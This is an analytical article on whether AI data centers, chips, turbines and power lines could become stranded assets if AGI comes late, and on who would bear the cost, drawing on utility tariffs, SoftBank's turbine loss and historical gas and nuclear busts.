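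Results since June have been mixed for Marcus's prediction. Anthropic's sales suggest that customers can't easily replace its product, and it takes in $5.40 or more for each dollar of computing used to serve them, a much wider margin than an airline earns on a ticket. But its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out costs such as stock-based pay, fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third, mainly because of expensive short-term computing, and OpenAI still loses money. The prediction would also be more likely to come true if AGI were late, because rivals would have time to catch up with the leaders.

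However, he was warning about profits, and his comparison is little guide to whether capacity would sit idle. Airlines fill most of their seats, so if AI companies came to resemble them, the data centers would be busy and the power plants would keep selling electricity, but lenders and shareholders would lose money.

Dylan Patel makes the best case that the shortage will last. Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt, several times the usual rent, so it can outbid almost anyone. Supply responds slowly because only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on a mirror supplier that has been slow to expand. Patel says less successful companies can still make money, because anyone can rent a rack at the usual price, run a free Chinese model on it and sell access online for more than the rent.

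That last point is his best evidence about ordinary demand, because those buyers are paying to use models that anyone can download. It shows that a gigawatt of data center capacity can earn enough to cover its rent today without AGI or a leading model. The next 120 GW might not, since each new seller of the same free model pushes down the price customers pay to use it.

The rest of his case depends more on AGI. In his forecast, the two leading companies bid up rents partly because they put a growing share of their chips into research aimed at building AGI. If these companies, the largest buyers, gave up on that goal, they would want fewer chips just as factories were finally producing more. Patel sees regulation as a more immediate threat. It could keep the best models off the market and hold down what a megawatt earns, so rents would fall even if the technology arrived on time.

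## Stranded assets: which parts would lose their value

A stranded asset loses most of its value before the end of its planned life because demand or the rules changed after its owner paid for it. If AGI comes late, some parts of an AI campus could be stranded within a few years, while others might keep most of their value. Much depends on whether other buyers want them and can use them where they are.

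### Telling a stranded asset from a disappointing one

An asset can open late, retire on schedule or earn less than planned without being stranded. A campus that opens in 2031 instead of 2028 can still earn what its owner planned once it opens. Chips retired after the five years their owner planned on have reached the end of their planned life. A data center that rents for $9 million per megawatt a year instead of the $12.5 million its owner hoped for is a poor investment, but another company would still buy it for a good part of what it cost.

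A practical test is to compare an asset's book value (the purchase price minus depreciation to date) with the most that anyone else would pay for it, minus the cost of moving or converting it. For example, a generator that cost $100 million and is halfway through a planned life of twenty years has a book value of $50 million. If it would sell for $40 million, the owner has lost a fifth of the remaining value, but if it would sell for only $15 million, the generator is stranded.

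The test applies to the asset, not its owner. If a developer goes bankrupt but its building and substation sell to a new owner at a fair price, those assets are not stranded. Even chips that run around the clock are stranded if their rent barely covers their electricity.

### Chips

Chips make up most of a data center's cost and have fewer other uses than any other part. Laboratories that simulate weather or molecules can use AI chips, but their budgets are tiny compared with AI companies' budgets. American export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which would otherwise be an obvious buyer. Racks that need liquid cooling also can't go into an ordinary data center without expensive changes. The realistic buyers are therefore other AI and cloud companies, which are likely to have surplus chips too if AGI is late.

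How much value an owner loses depends on how long its chips can earn money, and companies assume different lifespans in their accounts. In 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet depreciated their servers over six years. That January, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers from five years to five and a half, while Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, used six years, and its competitor Nebius used four.

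The number of years over which an owner depreciates its chips has a large effect on reported profit. The $30 billion of chips in a one-gigawatt data center cost $10 billion a year if spread over three years, but $5 billion a year if spread over six. If the owner chooses six years and the chips stop earning after three, it still has $15 billion of hardware on its books that is worth almost nothing. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that chips last two or three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

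Rental prices give some support to both sides. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and around $2 by late 2025, which suggests a short useful life. But much of that fall came from the end of an extreme shortage. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2025 that all of the company's A100 chips, released in 2020, were booked, and that a batch of H100s coming off contract had been rented again at 95 percent of the original price. He has an interest in long chip lives, but a customer's willingness to pay for a five-year-old chip is better evidence of how long chips stay useful than a company's accounting policy.

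A rough calculation shows why chips might run for six years but earn most of their money in the first two. Suppose the newest chips rent for $12.5 million per megawatt a year, each generation does four times as much work per watt as the one before, and customers pay only for the work done. Electricity costs about $0.6 million per megawatt a year.

| Chips | Yearly rent per megawatt | Left after electricity |
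|---|---|---|
| Newest generation | $12.5 million | $11.9 million |
| One generation old | $3.1 million | $2.5 million |
| Two generations old | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |

If a new generation of chips comes out every two years, a chip earns about three quarters of its six-year rent in the first two years. The prices CoreWeave reported fell much more slowly, because customers who cannot get new chips will pay well for old ones. A late AGI would probably end that shortage and bring rents closer to those in the table. A long contract protects the owner from falling rents as long as the tenant can keep paying.

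Whether to keep old chips running also depends on the supply of power. An owner with no spare electricity has to remove old chips to power new ones. New hardware costs about $6 million per megawatt a year over five years. That leaves $6.5 million of the rent, compared with $3.1 million from chips one generation old, so the owner replaces them. An owner with plenty of power can keep both. If AGI is late and developers have built more power supply than they need, chips may therefore stay in use longer while earning less. An investor in that situation would be safer assuming that chips will earn well for three years, though six is a reasonable estimate of how long they will draw electricity.

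### Buildings

The shell of a data center has many possible uses, but it is a small part of the cost. Abilene's eight buildings have about four million square feet. If a buyer paid $100 a square foot to use them as warehouses, which is probably high for a small city in west Texas, they would sell for about $400 million, while the project cost $31.2 billion. Most of the value of a data center building is in its electrical and cooling equipment, which a warehouse does not need.

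Another data center company would pay more but might not be able to use everything. A company that replaced each AI rack with an ordinary one would use only about a tenth of the power. Ordinary cloud customers also prefer sites near cities and other data centers, while AI developers have gone wherever they could get electricity.

A hall with cooling pipes and floors designed for racks of a little over 100 kilowatts may need rebuilding before it can hold racks of newer AI chips. Foxconn estimates that one gigawatt can support 3,557 Vera Rubin racks, or about 280 kilowatts of site power per rack. An AI building that stands empty for five years may therefore suit neither ordinary servers nor the latest AI chips, though refitting it should still cost less than building a new one.

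So far, owners with a site to spare have found tenants easily. Microsoft moved in next to Abilene after OpenAI gave up its expansion there, and SpaceX rented out spare capacity at a premium. Both deals were made during a shortage, so they are weak evidence of what an empty building would be worth if several AI companies cut back at once.

### Substations and generators

A substation is hard to move, but the right to draw a gigawatt from the grid is valuable to anyone who would otherwise wait years for it, including factories, battery operators and other data center companies. The owner can also sell the transformers separately to a buyer who needs the same voltages.

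Bitcoin mining provides a small precedent. Core Scientific, which ran large halls of mining computers, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 after the price of bitcoin fell. Its mining machines had lost most of their value, but its powered sites had not. In June 2024, five months after leaving bankruptcy, it signed twelve-year contracts to house CoreWeave's AI chips at some of them. But CoreWeave was another computing company in the middle of a boom. It would be much harder to find a customer for a one-gigawatt substation in a rural county if the computing industry were in trouble.

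On-site generators are easier to sell if they are small enough to transport. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators that the Texas supplier OnePWR had ordered from Caterpillar about two years earlier. OnePWR did not have the money to complete the purchase. 虎嗅网's *违约与天价大单齐飞，燃气轮机一机难求、二手货遭疯抢* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Financial Times reporting, reports that Anthropic got a price set before recent increases, delivery within two years and help with installation. The deal comes to $2,000 per kilowatt, which covers more than the machines themselves. Data centers were also buying used turbines and converting retired jet engines into generators.

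A large gas plant is hard to move, so its value depends heavily on whether it can sell to the grid. The plants at Paducah are meant to have that option. A plant that supplies only the data center next door has one customer, and if that customer leaves, the owner has to join the long queue for a grid connection.

### SoftBank's turbines

SoftBank, a partner in Stargate, lost $3.73 billion on power equipment in 2026, while such equipment was scarce. Its subsidiary Silver Bands 7 had been reserving factory capacity and ordering machines for American data centers since April 2025, because turbines take years to arrive and SoftBank did not want finished buildings to lack electricity. SoftBank reserved more than 13 GW, including some for future projects, according to 서 (2026), in *'닥공 경영' 손정의, AI 베팅 액셀만 밟다 5조 손실*, a Korean article that also draws on the Financial Times.

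By the end of September 2026, Silver Bands 7 had paid suppliers ¥1.5009 trillion ($9.48 billion). On November 10, SoftBank announced that it had changed its purchasing plans and booked a loss of ¥597.2 billion. According to *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese account of the company's report and slides, ¥457.0 billion ($2.85 billion) of the loss was advances that suppliers would not return, and ¥140.2 billion ($880 million) was the cost of changing and settling contracts.

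SoftBank cancelled only part of its 13 GW of gas turbine orders, according to 서, and most of the money it had paid is still attached to the orders it kept. News reports disagree about how much it cancelled. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* wrongly implies that it was all 13 GW. Heatmap's *It's the Artificial Intelligence Muddle Now* (2026) puts the cancelled part at about 4 GW, citing a post on X. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *“赌徒”孙正义，弃牌了？* (2026), says SoftBank cut nearly 30 percent of its bookings.

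These two estimates may have the same origin. SoftBank forfeited 30 percent of the advances it had paid, and 30 percent of 13 GW is 3.9 GW. But the cancelled orders would make up 30 percent of the gigawatts only if SoftBank had paid the same amount per gigawatt on them as on the orders it kept. SoftBank disclosed the loss in yen and dollars, and the accounts of its report contain no figure in gigawatts.

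The 4 GW figure may be wrong, because it implies that SoftBank forfeited about $710 per cancelled kilowatt, more than the $600 per kilowatt that 虎嗅网 gives as the expected price of a new turbine at the end of 2027. Either the advances also paid for other equipment, the cancelled turbines were unusually expensive, or SoftBank cancelled more than 4 GW. The safest conclusion is that SoftBank gave up a minority of what it had paid for, but the cancelled capacity is uncertain.

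EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) says the company's report attributed the loss to changing equipment requirements across its American projects. Many of the reserved turbines were small models with short delivery times, and the Financial Times linked most of the loss to these. Data center operators increasingly wanted turbines for permanent power, and larger models suit that use better because they burn less fuel per unit of electricity. SoftBank's finance chief said the company sometimes had to secure equipment before it finished checking a project, because time mattered more.

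The original contracts covered equipment for several sites, including the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, where OpenAI has signed a twenty-year lease. SoftBank said the loss was unrelated to that campus and that work there was going ahead as planned. It also said demand for data centers was higher than it had expected, and savings elsewhere would considerably exceed the cost of the change. Outsiders can't yet check those savings. Suppliers granted discounts of up to $2.1 billion on equipment SoftBank buys over the next ten years, but the discounts are conditional, and SoftBank did not count them as an asset.

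Most of this equipment was not stranded, judged by what another buyer would pay. SoftBank lost the money because its plans changed, while the suppliers kept its advances and could offer the freed production capacity to waiting customers. The evidence is weaker for the small turbines. If other companies had been eager to take over those orders at the original price, SoftBank would have had a reason to sell them instead of losing its deposits, as long as its contracts allowed a sale. SoftBank also said that shorter delivery times and lower equipment costs had become available since it ordered, so the small turbines may have lost some value even in a tight market.

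### A backlog into the 2030s

SoftBank's suppliers could afford to lose some orders. GE Vernova, the American company that reportedly made most of SoftBank's turbines, had 116 GW of turbine orders and reservations in July 2026 and was taking bookings for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By its third-quarter results, the total had risen to 122 GW, with deliveries extending into 2032 (凤凰网).

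Only about a fifth of GE Vernova's 122 GW is explicitly for data centers, and most of the rest is for traditional power companies. If every data center order were canceled, the company would still have about 98 GW to deliver. But many power companies are ordering turbines partly to serve data centers, so if AGI were late and they lowered their own forecasts, some of the 98 GW would be canceled too.

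Turbine manufacturers worldwide expected about 120 GW of orders in 2026 and could make 60 to 70 GW a year, according to JPMorgan estimates cited by 凤凰网. Orders could therefore fall by more than 40 percent before factories had spare capacity. The expected turbine price of $600 per kilowatt is nearly three times the 2019 level, so prices could also fall a long way and still be higher than before the boom.

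The shortage will eventually end, because high prices bring in more suppliers. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Sonal Patel, 2026), in the trade magazine POWER, reports that the Italian manufacturer has returned to the U.S. market while GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power expand production. If a company cancels its order in 2026, another buyer takes its place in the queue. If it instead takes delivery in 2032, after the factories have grown and perhaps after investors have stopped expecting AGI soon, the turbine could be worth much less than the company paid.

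### The gas plant bust of the early 2000s

American power companies have overbuilt gas plants before. Between 2000 and 2005 they added roughly 200 GW of gas-fired capacity, including more than 50 GW in 2002 alone. The total equals more than a quarter of the country's peak demand in 2024. Many of the builders were merchant generators, which sold electricity at market prices without a guaranteed customer. New rules had opened power markets to them, and shortages in California in 2000 and 2001 had made the business look very profitable.

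Wholesale profits collapsed in several regions within about two years because so many plants opened at the same time. Lenders became wary of energy companies after Enron failed in December 2001, and natural gas prices rose. NRG Energy, Mirant and PG&E's National Energy Group all filed for bankruptcy in 2003. Calpine, which had built one of the largest fleets of new gas plants, filed in December 2005 with about $22 billion of debt.

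Some of these plants were clearly stranded. In 2004 Duke Energy agreed to sell eight of them in the American Southeast, with a combined capacity of 5,325 MW, for $475 million, or $89 per kilowatt. Similar plants had cost roughly $400 to $600 per kilowatt to build a few years earlier. Duke had lost about four fifths or more of the plants' value, even though the turbines worked well.

Most of the plants built in the boom stayed open under new owners or restructured companies, and their use eventually rose. Combined-cycle plants, the more efficient gas plants, ran at about 35 percent of capacity on average in 2005 and 56 percent in 2015. American electricity demand barely grew in the second half of that period. The plants ran more mainly because shale drilling made gas cheap enough for them to take business from coal plants. In January 2026 Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator,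 completed its purchase of Calpine, a deal valued at $26.6 billion, including debt, when it was announced. That comes to nearly $1,000 per kilowatt for a fleet of about 27 GW, though the price also covered geothermal plants and a retail electricity business.

Later buyers often profited from the recovery instead of the investors who had paid for construction. Calpine's original shareholders lost almost everything, while investors who bought plants cheaply after the crash could wait at little cost for the market to improve. If AGI is late, the first owners of grid-connected gas plants could likewise take the loss, and later owners could get useful plants at a discount. A recovery is less certain this time, because nobody can count on fuel prices falling again as they did after shale drilling.

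Turbine orders also went differently in that bust. Calpine wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment orders in 2002, when its competitors were cancelling too and manufacturers had few other customers waiting. SoftBank cancelled alone and in a seller's market. If AI companies gave up on early AGI together, they would be cancelling turbine orders in conditions much more like those Calpine faced.

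Nearly all the plants of 2002 were connected to the grid, so they could sell a little power in bad years and more as conditions improved. Many AI power plants lack this advantage. An isolated plant beside an empty data center cannot earn anything while it waits for a connection, so its owner may do better to sell the turbines and abandon the rest.

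## Who pays for power lines and plants if the demand does not come

Most investors who overbuilt gas plants in the early 2000s lost their own money, because nobody had guaranteed them customers. A regulated utility, by contrast, has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its area, and the state commission that sets its prices normally lets it charge customers for whatever it reasonably builds. If a utility builds a power line for a data center that closes because AGI is late, households and other businesses may have to pay for the line.

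### How a utility recovers an investment

When a utility finishes a line or plant, it asks the commission to add the cost to its rate base, the total investment on which it may earn a profit. Each year it collects part of the original cost (depreciation) and a return on the part not yet recovered, on top of fuel, wages and other running costs. The commission divides this total among classes of customers, such as households and factories, and sets prices to cover each class's share.

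Losing a large customer hardly reduces a utility's total costs, so at the next rate review the commission has to divide nearly the same sum among the remaining customers. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that costs can also shift while the large customer stays, because other customer classes have to cover any costs that its rates do not.

The commission can refuse to pass on a cost to customers if the utility acted imprudently or, in many states, if the asset is not "used and useful". The prudence test often favors the utility because it depends on what managers knew when they made the decision. A utility that builds in 2027 for a customer with a signed contract can argue that it acted reasonably, even if the customer is bankrupt by 2032. In April 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court upheld $74.5 million in charges that AEP Ohio had collected from customers for older power plants, according to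 Court News Ohio's *Customer Charges for Operating Older Power Plants Upheld*. In a draft of the state's audit, the auditors had described the contract behind the charges as bad for customers, but they still judged the utility's conduct prudent.

Who bears the risk also depends on who owns the power plants. In Georgia and Virginia, utilities own both plants and lines, and customers can end up paying for either. In Ohio and most of Texas, separate companies own the plants and sell at market prices, so their investors take the first loss on a plant and customers bear the risk only for the lines.

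### A $1 billion example

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant and line for one data center. It recovers the cost evenly over 40 years, at $25 million a year, and earns an 8 percent return on the unrecovered balance. The data center has a 15-year contract but shuts down at the end of year 5. By then it has paid $505 million, of which $380 million was return and $125 million repaid the original cost. The utility still has $875 million to recover, and the next year's charge is $95 million. If a million other customers cover that charge, each pays $95.

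The table shows how the contract divides the $875 million. Later payments are discounted at 8 percent a year to the day the data center leaves.

| Contract terms | Data center still pays | Left for others |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum payment and no exit fee | $0 | $875 million |
| Exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges | $237 million | $638 million |
| 85 percent of the yearly charge until year 15 | $498 million | $377 million |
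| The same 85 percent minimum, but the owner is bankrupt and posted no collateral | Little or nothing | Up to $875 million |

If the demand does not come, the utility's remaining customers cover the loss, unless the utility commission makes shareholders absorb part of it. The loss would be smaller if a new customer took over the capacity or the utility sold the plant's output elsewhere.

Even if the data center stays for all 15 years and pays in full, $625 million of the cost is still left to recover. Contracts in recent filings are somewhat longer. RTO Insider describes a typical one as a ramp of four to five years followed by 12 to 15 years at full load. The equipment often lasts more than 30 or 40 years. In the example, a 20-year contract would still leave half the cost of the plant and line to recover.

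### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

A large-load tariff sets special terms for very large electricity customers to keep other customers from paying these costs. One of the best-documented examples is from AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and the data centers around it. The utility had stopped connecting new data centers while it worked out the terms. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other companies backed one settlement. AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others backed a stricter one, which the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted in July 2025 (PUCO, 2025).

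AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centers of 25 MW or more. For sites above about 117 MW, the minimum monthly payment works out to 85 percent of contracted capacity. A campus that contracts for 1 GW therefore pays for delivery of at least 850 MW, even if it draws only 200 MW. Smaller sites have lower minimums, starting at about 60 percent. The minimum under the previous tariff was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys.

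The contract covers a ramp-up period of up to four years and the eight years after it. During the ramp, the customer has to contract for at least 50, 65, 80 and then 90 percent of its final capacity. The customer can leave early only after five years at full capacity, and then has to pay 36 months of minimum charges. With a four-year ramp, nine years of service plus the three-year fee equal the twelve years of payments the customer would make by staying. Leaving early therefore saves the customer nothing, and this exit fee protects the utility more firmly than the one in the table.

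Customers must also post collateral equal to half their total minimum charges under the contract. In the $1 billion example, the same formula would require about $580 million, more than the $498 million in minimum payments still owed when the data center closes. If the utility held all of this collateral, a bankruptcy would leave other customers no worse off than an ordinary closure. A company is exempt if it has credit ratings of at least A- and A3 and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. The largest technology companies can probably pass this test, but a heavily indebted neocloud (a young company that rents out AI chips) probably cannot.

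A customer can transfer up to 25 percent of its capacity to another data center under the same terms, but this helps little if AGI comes late and all the data centers cut back at once.

The tariff mainly covers power lines. If a customer pays an exit fee or forfeits collateral, the agreement quoted in POWER Magazine requires AEP Ohio to record the money as a debt to its customers, with interest, so that it does not recover the same cost twice. In August 2026 the commission added a rule for energy. According to PUCO, a data center that returns to AEP Ohio's default supply must give 180 days' notice, and the utility will buy electricity for it separately and charge it the full cost.

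### What happened to the queue

AEP Ohio had reported interest from data centers that would need 30,000 MW, about three times its peak demand in recent years. According to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), developers representing 13,000 MW paid for an engineering study after the utility's new data center tariff took effect, and developers representing 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of the original total, signed contracts.

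AEP Ohio says the drop from 30,000 MW of requests shows that the tariff filters out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association replies that the 30,000 MW was a figure for the media that the utility never used as a planning forecast, and that AEP has not lowered the forecast it gives the regional grid operator. Both could be right. The tariff got developers to reveal which projects they would pay for, but the drop overstates how much unnecessary construction the tariff prevented, since AEP Ohio might never have built for most of the requests.

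The tariff also exempts about 68 percent of the nearly 18,000 MW that AEP Ohio has under contract, because data centers had already signed for 12,219 MW on older terms. The commission could change that in a pending rate case. Manufacturers are challenging the tariff at the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that a utility should not single out one industry. The state's consumer advocate filed a brief in March 2026 defending the tariff (Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026)).

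### How far the tariffs have spread

Three dozen utilities had adopted new large-load tariffs by December 2025, according to an Enverus Intelligence Research count reported by Utility Dive. State legislatures followed in 2026. McGuireWoods (2026) lists a Tennessee law that bars utilities from shifting the cost of data center connections to households, an Oklahoma law that requires separate terms for large data centers, and a New Jersey law that puts large loads in their own class.

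The protection is often weaker for power plants than for lines. From January 2027, large customers of Dominion Energy in Virginia will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted demand for lines but only 60 percent for generation. With a 60 percent minimum, the data center in the example would owe $351 million when it closed, and others would have to pay $524 million.

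Tariffs also do little about the cost of lines that several states share. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, spreads half the cost of its largest new lines across its whole region. A line built for data centers in Virginia can therefore raise bills in Ohio, whatever the Ohio commission requires of data centers in Ohio.

A minimum payment also protects other customers only if the company that owes it can pay. Scott Engstrom of the software company GridX told Utility Dive that if a customer fails and leaves a gap of $100 million or $500 million, somebody has to decide whether other customers or the utility's shareholders cover it. A cooperative has no outside shareholders, so the loss would fall on its other customers. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative expected data centers to account for more than 95 percent of its energy sales by 2032, which would leave a very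 small customer base to cover a default by its largest customers.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) proposes a stricter rule that would have developers guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance. The price of the insurance would reflect how likely insurers think a default is, and AI companies would pay for that risk instead of households. The insurance would cost the most for companies that depend on AGI arriving early.

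### Duplicate and speculative requests

A developer looking for a site has good reason to ask several utilities for power, because a request costs little and the wait can last years. If a developer asks five utilities to supply the same 1 GW campus, each may count the full 1 GW, for a total of 5 GW. Some developers also ask for power before they have a tenant, hoping to sell the site once it has a connection.

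The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had 41 GW of requests from large customers of all kinds in early 2024 and 99 GW a year later (Lovins). By August 2026 it had 474 GW (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Texas’ 474GW Data Centre Ramp up in Doubt*, 2026). One utility, Oncor, had nearly 300 GW of that total (Penrod, *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*, 2026).

Utilities know that many of these projects will never open, but they don't know which ones. They also earn a return on what they build, so they have less reason than their customers to doubt a high forecast. Energy Central's *Georgia Power’s large load pipeline shrinks by 6 GW* reports that 33 projects have dropped out since 2023 and that staff at the state's utility commission worry the company is building plants for speculative demand. Georgia Power says its signed contracts rose slightly as the pipeline shrank.

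Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than requests, but some bind customers more than others. AEP (2025), the parent company of AEP Ohio, told PJM that binding take-or-pay contracts backed 77 percent of its large projects through 2030. Less complete letters of agreement backed the other 23 percent. In Ohio, a customer that signs such a letter must repay construction costs if it cancels before service starts, but this obligation ends once the project is complete.

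Inflated forecasts can raise bills before anyone builds a line. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a later year, and its demand forecast helps set the price. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, then hit the auction's cap in each of the next two years, at $329 and $333. PJM's market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for 2025–26 to data centers, including some that had not yet opened. Customers do not get this money back if the data centers never open. But each auction covers only one year, so customers can stop overpaying once the forecast falls, whereas they may pay for an unnecessary line for 40 years.

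### Why Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Two weeks after the November 2026 elections, Wilden reported Orennia's estimate that 191 GW was at risk. Most of it is probably in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, because voters there had just elected governors who promised to pause new data centers.

Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, gives separate figures from Cleanview's project tracker.

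| State | Planned capacity | What the governor-elect proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 88.4 GW | A halt to new data centers and approvals until the state passes new laws |
| Ohio | 21.9 GW | A pause until data centers pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy, among other conditions |
| Georgia | 20.2 GW | A pause on all new construction |

The three states total 130.5 GW. Thomas counts 158.6 GW across all nine states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause. Orennia's total is larger, and the two firms may count projects differently.

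Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections on August 3 and ordered an audit of every data center request. He warned that developers who withheld details of their ownership and finances could lose access to the grid (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Abbott lifted the pause on November 17, and ERCOT's audit report is due in mid-December (Capstone, *This Year's Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*).

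Capacity at risk may still be built. Rystad Energy calculates in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay only about 3 GW. Rystad had never expected most of the announced projects to open. It forecasts that 121 GW of the 300 GW announced will be added between 2027 and 2030, and only 16 percent of the capacity it expects still needs approval. Rystad thinks stricter financial terms will remove more speculative projects than temporary pauses will.

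A paused project puts ordinary customers at less financial risk than one with a signed contract and a power plant under construction. Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, had 17 GW of contracted large loads by August 2026, including a 3.2 GW OpenAI data center near Savannah (Lutz 2026, *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*). If AGI is late and those large customers cut back in the 2030s, Georgia households could have to pay for power plants as well as power lines.

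### Federal rules and company promises

State commissions have traditionally decided how large customers connect to the grid. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to take a larger role, and in December FERC told the grid operator PJM to write clearer rules for data centers next to power plants. These data centers could reduce their grid charges by not counting the power they took directly from the plant. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) expected new rules to make sites above 50 MW pay full transmission charges. Other customers would then pay less of the cost of the grid, which these data centers rely on when the plant next door breaks down.

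In January 2026 the Trump administration and thirteen governors urged PJM to require technology companies to sign 15-year contracts for new power plants, and PJM began planning an emergency purchase of capacity. Bills then in Congress offered less protection. Heatmap's *Bring Your Own Generation Comes With Its Own Risks* found that one would only have states "consider" longer minimum contracts, while two others mentioned neither contract length nor stranded costs. By July, Congress was advancing protections for other customers, and the White House had expanded a voluntary pledge by companies to pay their own way (Patel 2026, *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*).

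In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay all the grid upgrade costs for its data centers, help bring new generation online and cover the electricity price increases its sites cause, according to Capacity's *Anthropic to shoulder price hikes from its US data centres* (2026). If AGI is late, the risk to other customers depends on how Anthropic pays. If it pays for a substation before the utility builds it, the cost never enters the rate base, and other customers owe nothing if the company leaves. If it pays through monthly charges, they may have to cover whatever it has not yet paid.

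Anthropic's promise to cover price increases protects other customers less than collateral or advance payment does, because Anthropic would have to keep paying even if its revenue fell. A delay to AGI could leave those customers paying for unused equipment just when Anthropic is short of cash. With collateral or advance payment, the utility already holds the money.

In Ohio, five data center companies voluntarily gave $8.4 million to a fund that helps AEP customers with their bills, enough to give about 21,000 people $400 each (Shillcock 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*). That amount would cover less than a tenth of the $95 million that other customers in the example would owe in the first year after the data center closed.

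### The nuclear plants of the 1970s and 1980s

In the early 1970s, American utilities expected electricity demand to keep growing by about 7 percent a year, which would have doubled it in a decade. Between 1973 and 1983 it grew by only about a quarter. Utilities canceled more than 100 reactor orders, some after spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on construction. Slower demand growth was a major reason, along with high interest rates, construction delays and stricter safety rules.

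States decided who paid for canceled plants. Many state commissions let utilities recover what they had spent from customers over about ten years, but without a return, so shareholders gave up the profit. Ohio was stricter, and in 1981 its supreme court refused to let Cleveland Electric Illuminating charge customers for its share of four canceled reactors. In 1989 the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that likewise kept the cost of canceled plants out of customers' bills.

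The best-known failure involved the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities that set out to build five reactors. The estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to $24 billion, and in January 1982 the group canceled the fourth and fifth reactors. Eighty-eight utilities had agreed to pay for those two whether or not they ever produced electricity. AI companies now sign similar take-or-pay contracts. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had lacked the legal power to make that agreement. The group then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in American history at the time, and bondholders lost much of their money.

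Customers still paid for the first three reactors because the federal Bonneville Power Administration had backed their debt under different contracts. Only one of the three opened, and households across the Northwest spent decades paying for the other two.

AI's demand for power comes from far fewer customers than the demand utilities were planning for in 1973. A utility then could not have asked millions of households to sign twelve-year contracts for power they might need later, but a utility today can ask OpenAI or Microsoft to sign one. Having so few customers makes it easier to settle in advance who pays if the forecast is wrong, but also easier for a single bankruptcy to undo the arrangement. An AI company with falling revenue cannot keep its promise by raising prices, as the 88 utilities in the Northwest could have, because its customers can leave and theirs were captive.

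## Whether the buildout is a financial bubble

An AI company can keep its promises to a utility only while it has money, and the companies building data centers depend on borrowing much more than they did a year ago. Many investors ask whether the buildout is a bubble, a word they use for three separate problems. Overpricing means shares or bonds cost more than any reasonable estimate of future earnings justifies. Overcapacity means companies have built more than customers want to use. Fragile debt means borrowers can repay only if their business keeps growing or lenders keep making new loans.

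Each problem can occur without the others. Cisco, which made internet equipment, was overpriced in March 2000, when it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its shares did not regain that price until December 2025, but it had little debt and stayed in business, and no lender suffered. If Google built a data center with its own cash and left it half empty, it would have overcapacity, but no lender would lose money. CoreWeave has fragile debt without overcapacity. Its revenue rose 168 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), yet a few weeks earlier its bonds had fallen to prices that implied a high risk of default.

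A late AGI would hurt lenders and shareholders differently. If investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, a two-year delay in all of a company's AI profits makes those profits worth 17 percent less today. Shareholders can survive a loss of that size, which is similar to what they lose in a bad year. But a company whose loan falls due during the delay may have no money to repay its lenders.

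The evidence of overpricing is mixed. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, summarizes the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, which found American share prices high relative to earnings by historical standards. Over the past year, shares had become cheaper relative to forecast earnings, because analysts had raised their forecasts. If those forecasts assume that AGI comes early, a delay would make the same share prices look much too high. AI companies are short of chips now, so overcapacity is a risk for 2028 and later, but fragile debt is already visible.

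### How the money reaches a data center

The largest cloud companies used to pay for most of their data centers with profits from advertising, online shopping and software, which the Fed found had limited their need to borrow. In 2026 they began to sell bonds on a scale normally associated with governments. Amazon is the world's fourth-largest bond issuer this year, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy, according to Bloomberg data in 董's *AI争夺资本！* (2026).

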